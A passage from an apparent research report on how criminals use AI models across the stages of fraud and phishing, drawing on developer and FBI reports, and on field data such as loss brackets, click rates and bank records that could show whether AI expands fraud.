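Unlike filters and victims, AI developers can see what attackers ask models to do. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes attackers asking models to recommend remote access tools and cloud services, and to research particular jobs so that the attackers can invent a convincing applicant. Microsoft associates the job research with North Korean groups. It fits a fraud described by the FBI, in which North Korea has thousands of people pose as remote IT workers to earn money for its weapons programme.

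Earlier reports by OpenAI and Google, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite, mention phishing, research on victims and help with simple code. Anthropic reported in 2025 that criminals use AI at every stage of fraud. Together with the other field evidence, these accounts cover most of a scam:

| Stage | What criminals use AI for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Choosing tools and online services | Microsoft |
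| Inventing a sender | Fake profiles and job applicants | FBI, Microsoft |
| Writing | Correcting text and rewording it | Hao and colleagues |
| Building websites | Fake login pages made with AI site builders | Proofpoint |
| Talking to victims | Translation, scripts and thousands of varied conversations | FBI, former scam workers |

Building websites may have been a more important criminal use of AI than writing emails. Security MEA's *Cybercriminals Exploit AI Website Creation App For Phishing* reproduces an earlier statement in which Proofpoint judged that AI-written emails had made little difference, but that services that build a website in minutes were making crime easier. Criminals had used one such service, Lovable, to create and host phishing pages. An evaluator who tests only a chatbot's emails would miss this use.

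Conversations matter more than emails for losses. Complaints about investment fraud account for most of the AI-related losses, and the FBI says investment fraudsters use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Yet the tests on people mostly use emails and end when someone clicks a link. The study by Gressel and colleagues, which staged a week of friendship with 22 volunteers, is closer to this kind of fraud than any of the large email trials.

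Developers' reports can show that criminals use models in a particular way, but not how common that use is. Each company can report only the misuse it detects on its own models. If it closes 100 fraudsters' accounts one year and 200 the next, fraud may have doubled or the company may have searched more thoroughly. Criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers never appear in these reports. The reports may also over-represent careless criminals, who are easier to catch, and interesting cases, because developers choose which cases to publish.

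### Field data that would settle it

If models mainly save criminals effort, the same gangs will commit much the same frauds with fewer people, but if models expand fraud, the victims will include people whom criminals wouldn't have bothered to target before.

| What to measure | If models mainly save effort | If models expand fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Share of phishing emails with correct facts about the recipient | Little change | Rises |
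| Victims of targeted fraud who lose less than about $600 | Little change | Rise faster than victims of larger losses |
| Fraud in less widely spoken languages | Grows at the same rate as fraud in English | Grows faster |
| Victims per gang | Little change | Rise |

The second row follows from the earlier break-even points of about $615 for a handwritten email and $13 for an automated one. If automation is changing who gets targeted, the number of people losing between $13 and $615 should rise first. The FBI already records the loss in each complaint, so it could publish how many complaints fall into each range. It would need to separate targeted fraud from generic phishing, which has always reached people with little to lose.

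Mail providers could supply the first row. They would need a random sample that includes emails their filters missed, which they can collect by having people check delivered mail or by running decoy mailboxes with no filter. They could also use a calibrated detector to label which phishing emails are AI-written, then compare how often people click on those and on the others. If 1% of recipients click on human-written phishing and 1.2% click on AI-written phishing, the provider would need about 43,000 delivered emails of each type to detect the difference. That is far too many for most trials but a small number for a large provider. As with profits, the comparison should be between emails from the same gang where possible.

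Surveys could deal with under-reporting. If researchers asked a random sample of the public the same questions every year, changes in how people complain to the FBI wouldn't affect the trend. But respondents wouldn't know any better than complainants whether a model wrote the messages they received, so a survey could measure growth in fraud but not identify its cause.

The most direct evidence would come from combining what developers and banks know. When a developer closes a fraud gang's account, it knows the gang used a model and doesn't have to guess from the style of an email. If the law allows the developer to pass on payment details found in the conversations, a bank could count how much money the gang received in the weeks before and after it lost access. A lasting fall would show that the model had increased the gang's income. If the takings stayed the same, either the model hadn't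 mattered much or the gang had quickly found another one. The developer could help tell these apart by delaying some closures at random for a few days, but that would let known fraud continue. A more acceptable approach is to compare how much gangs' takings fell when they lost a hosted model, before and after free open-weight models became good enough to replace it.
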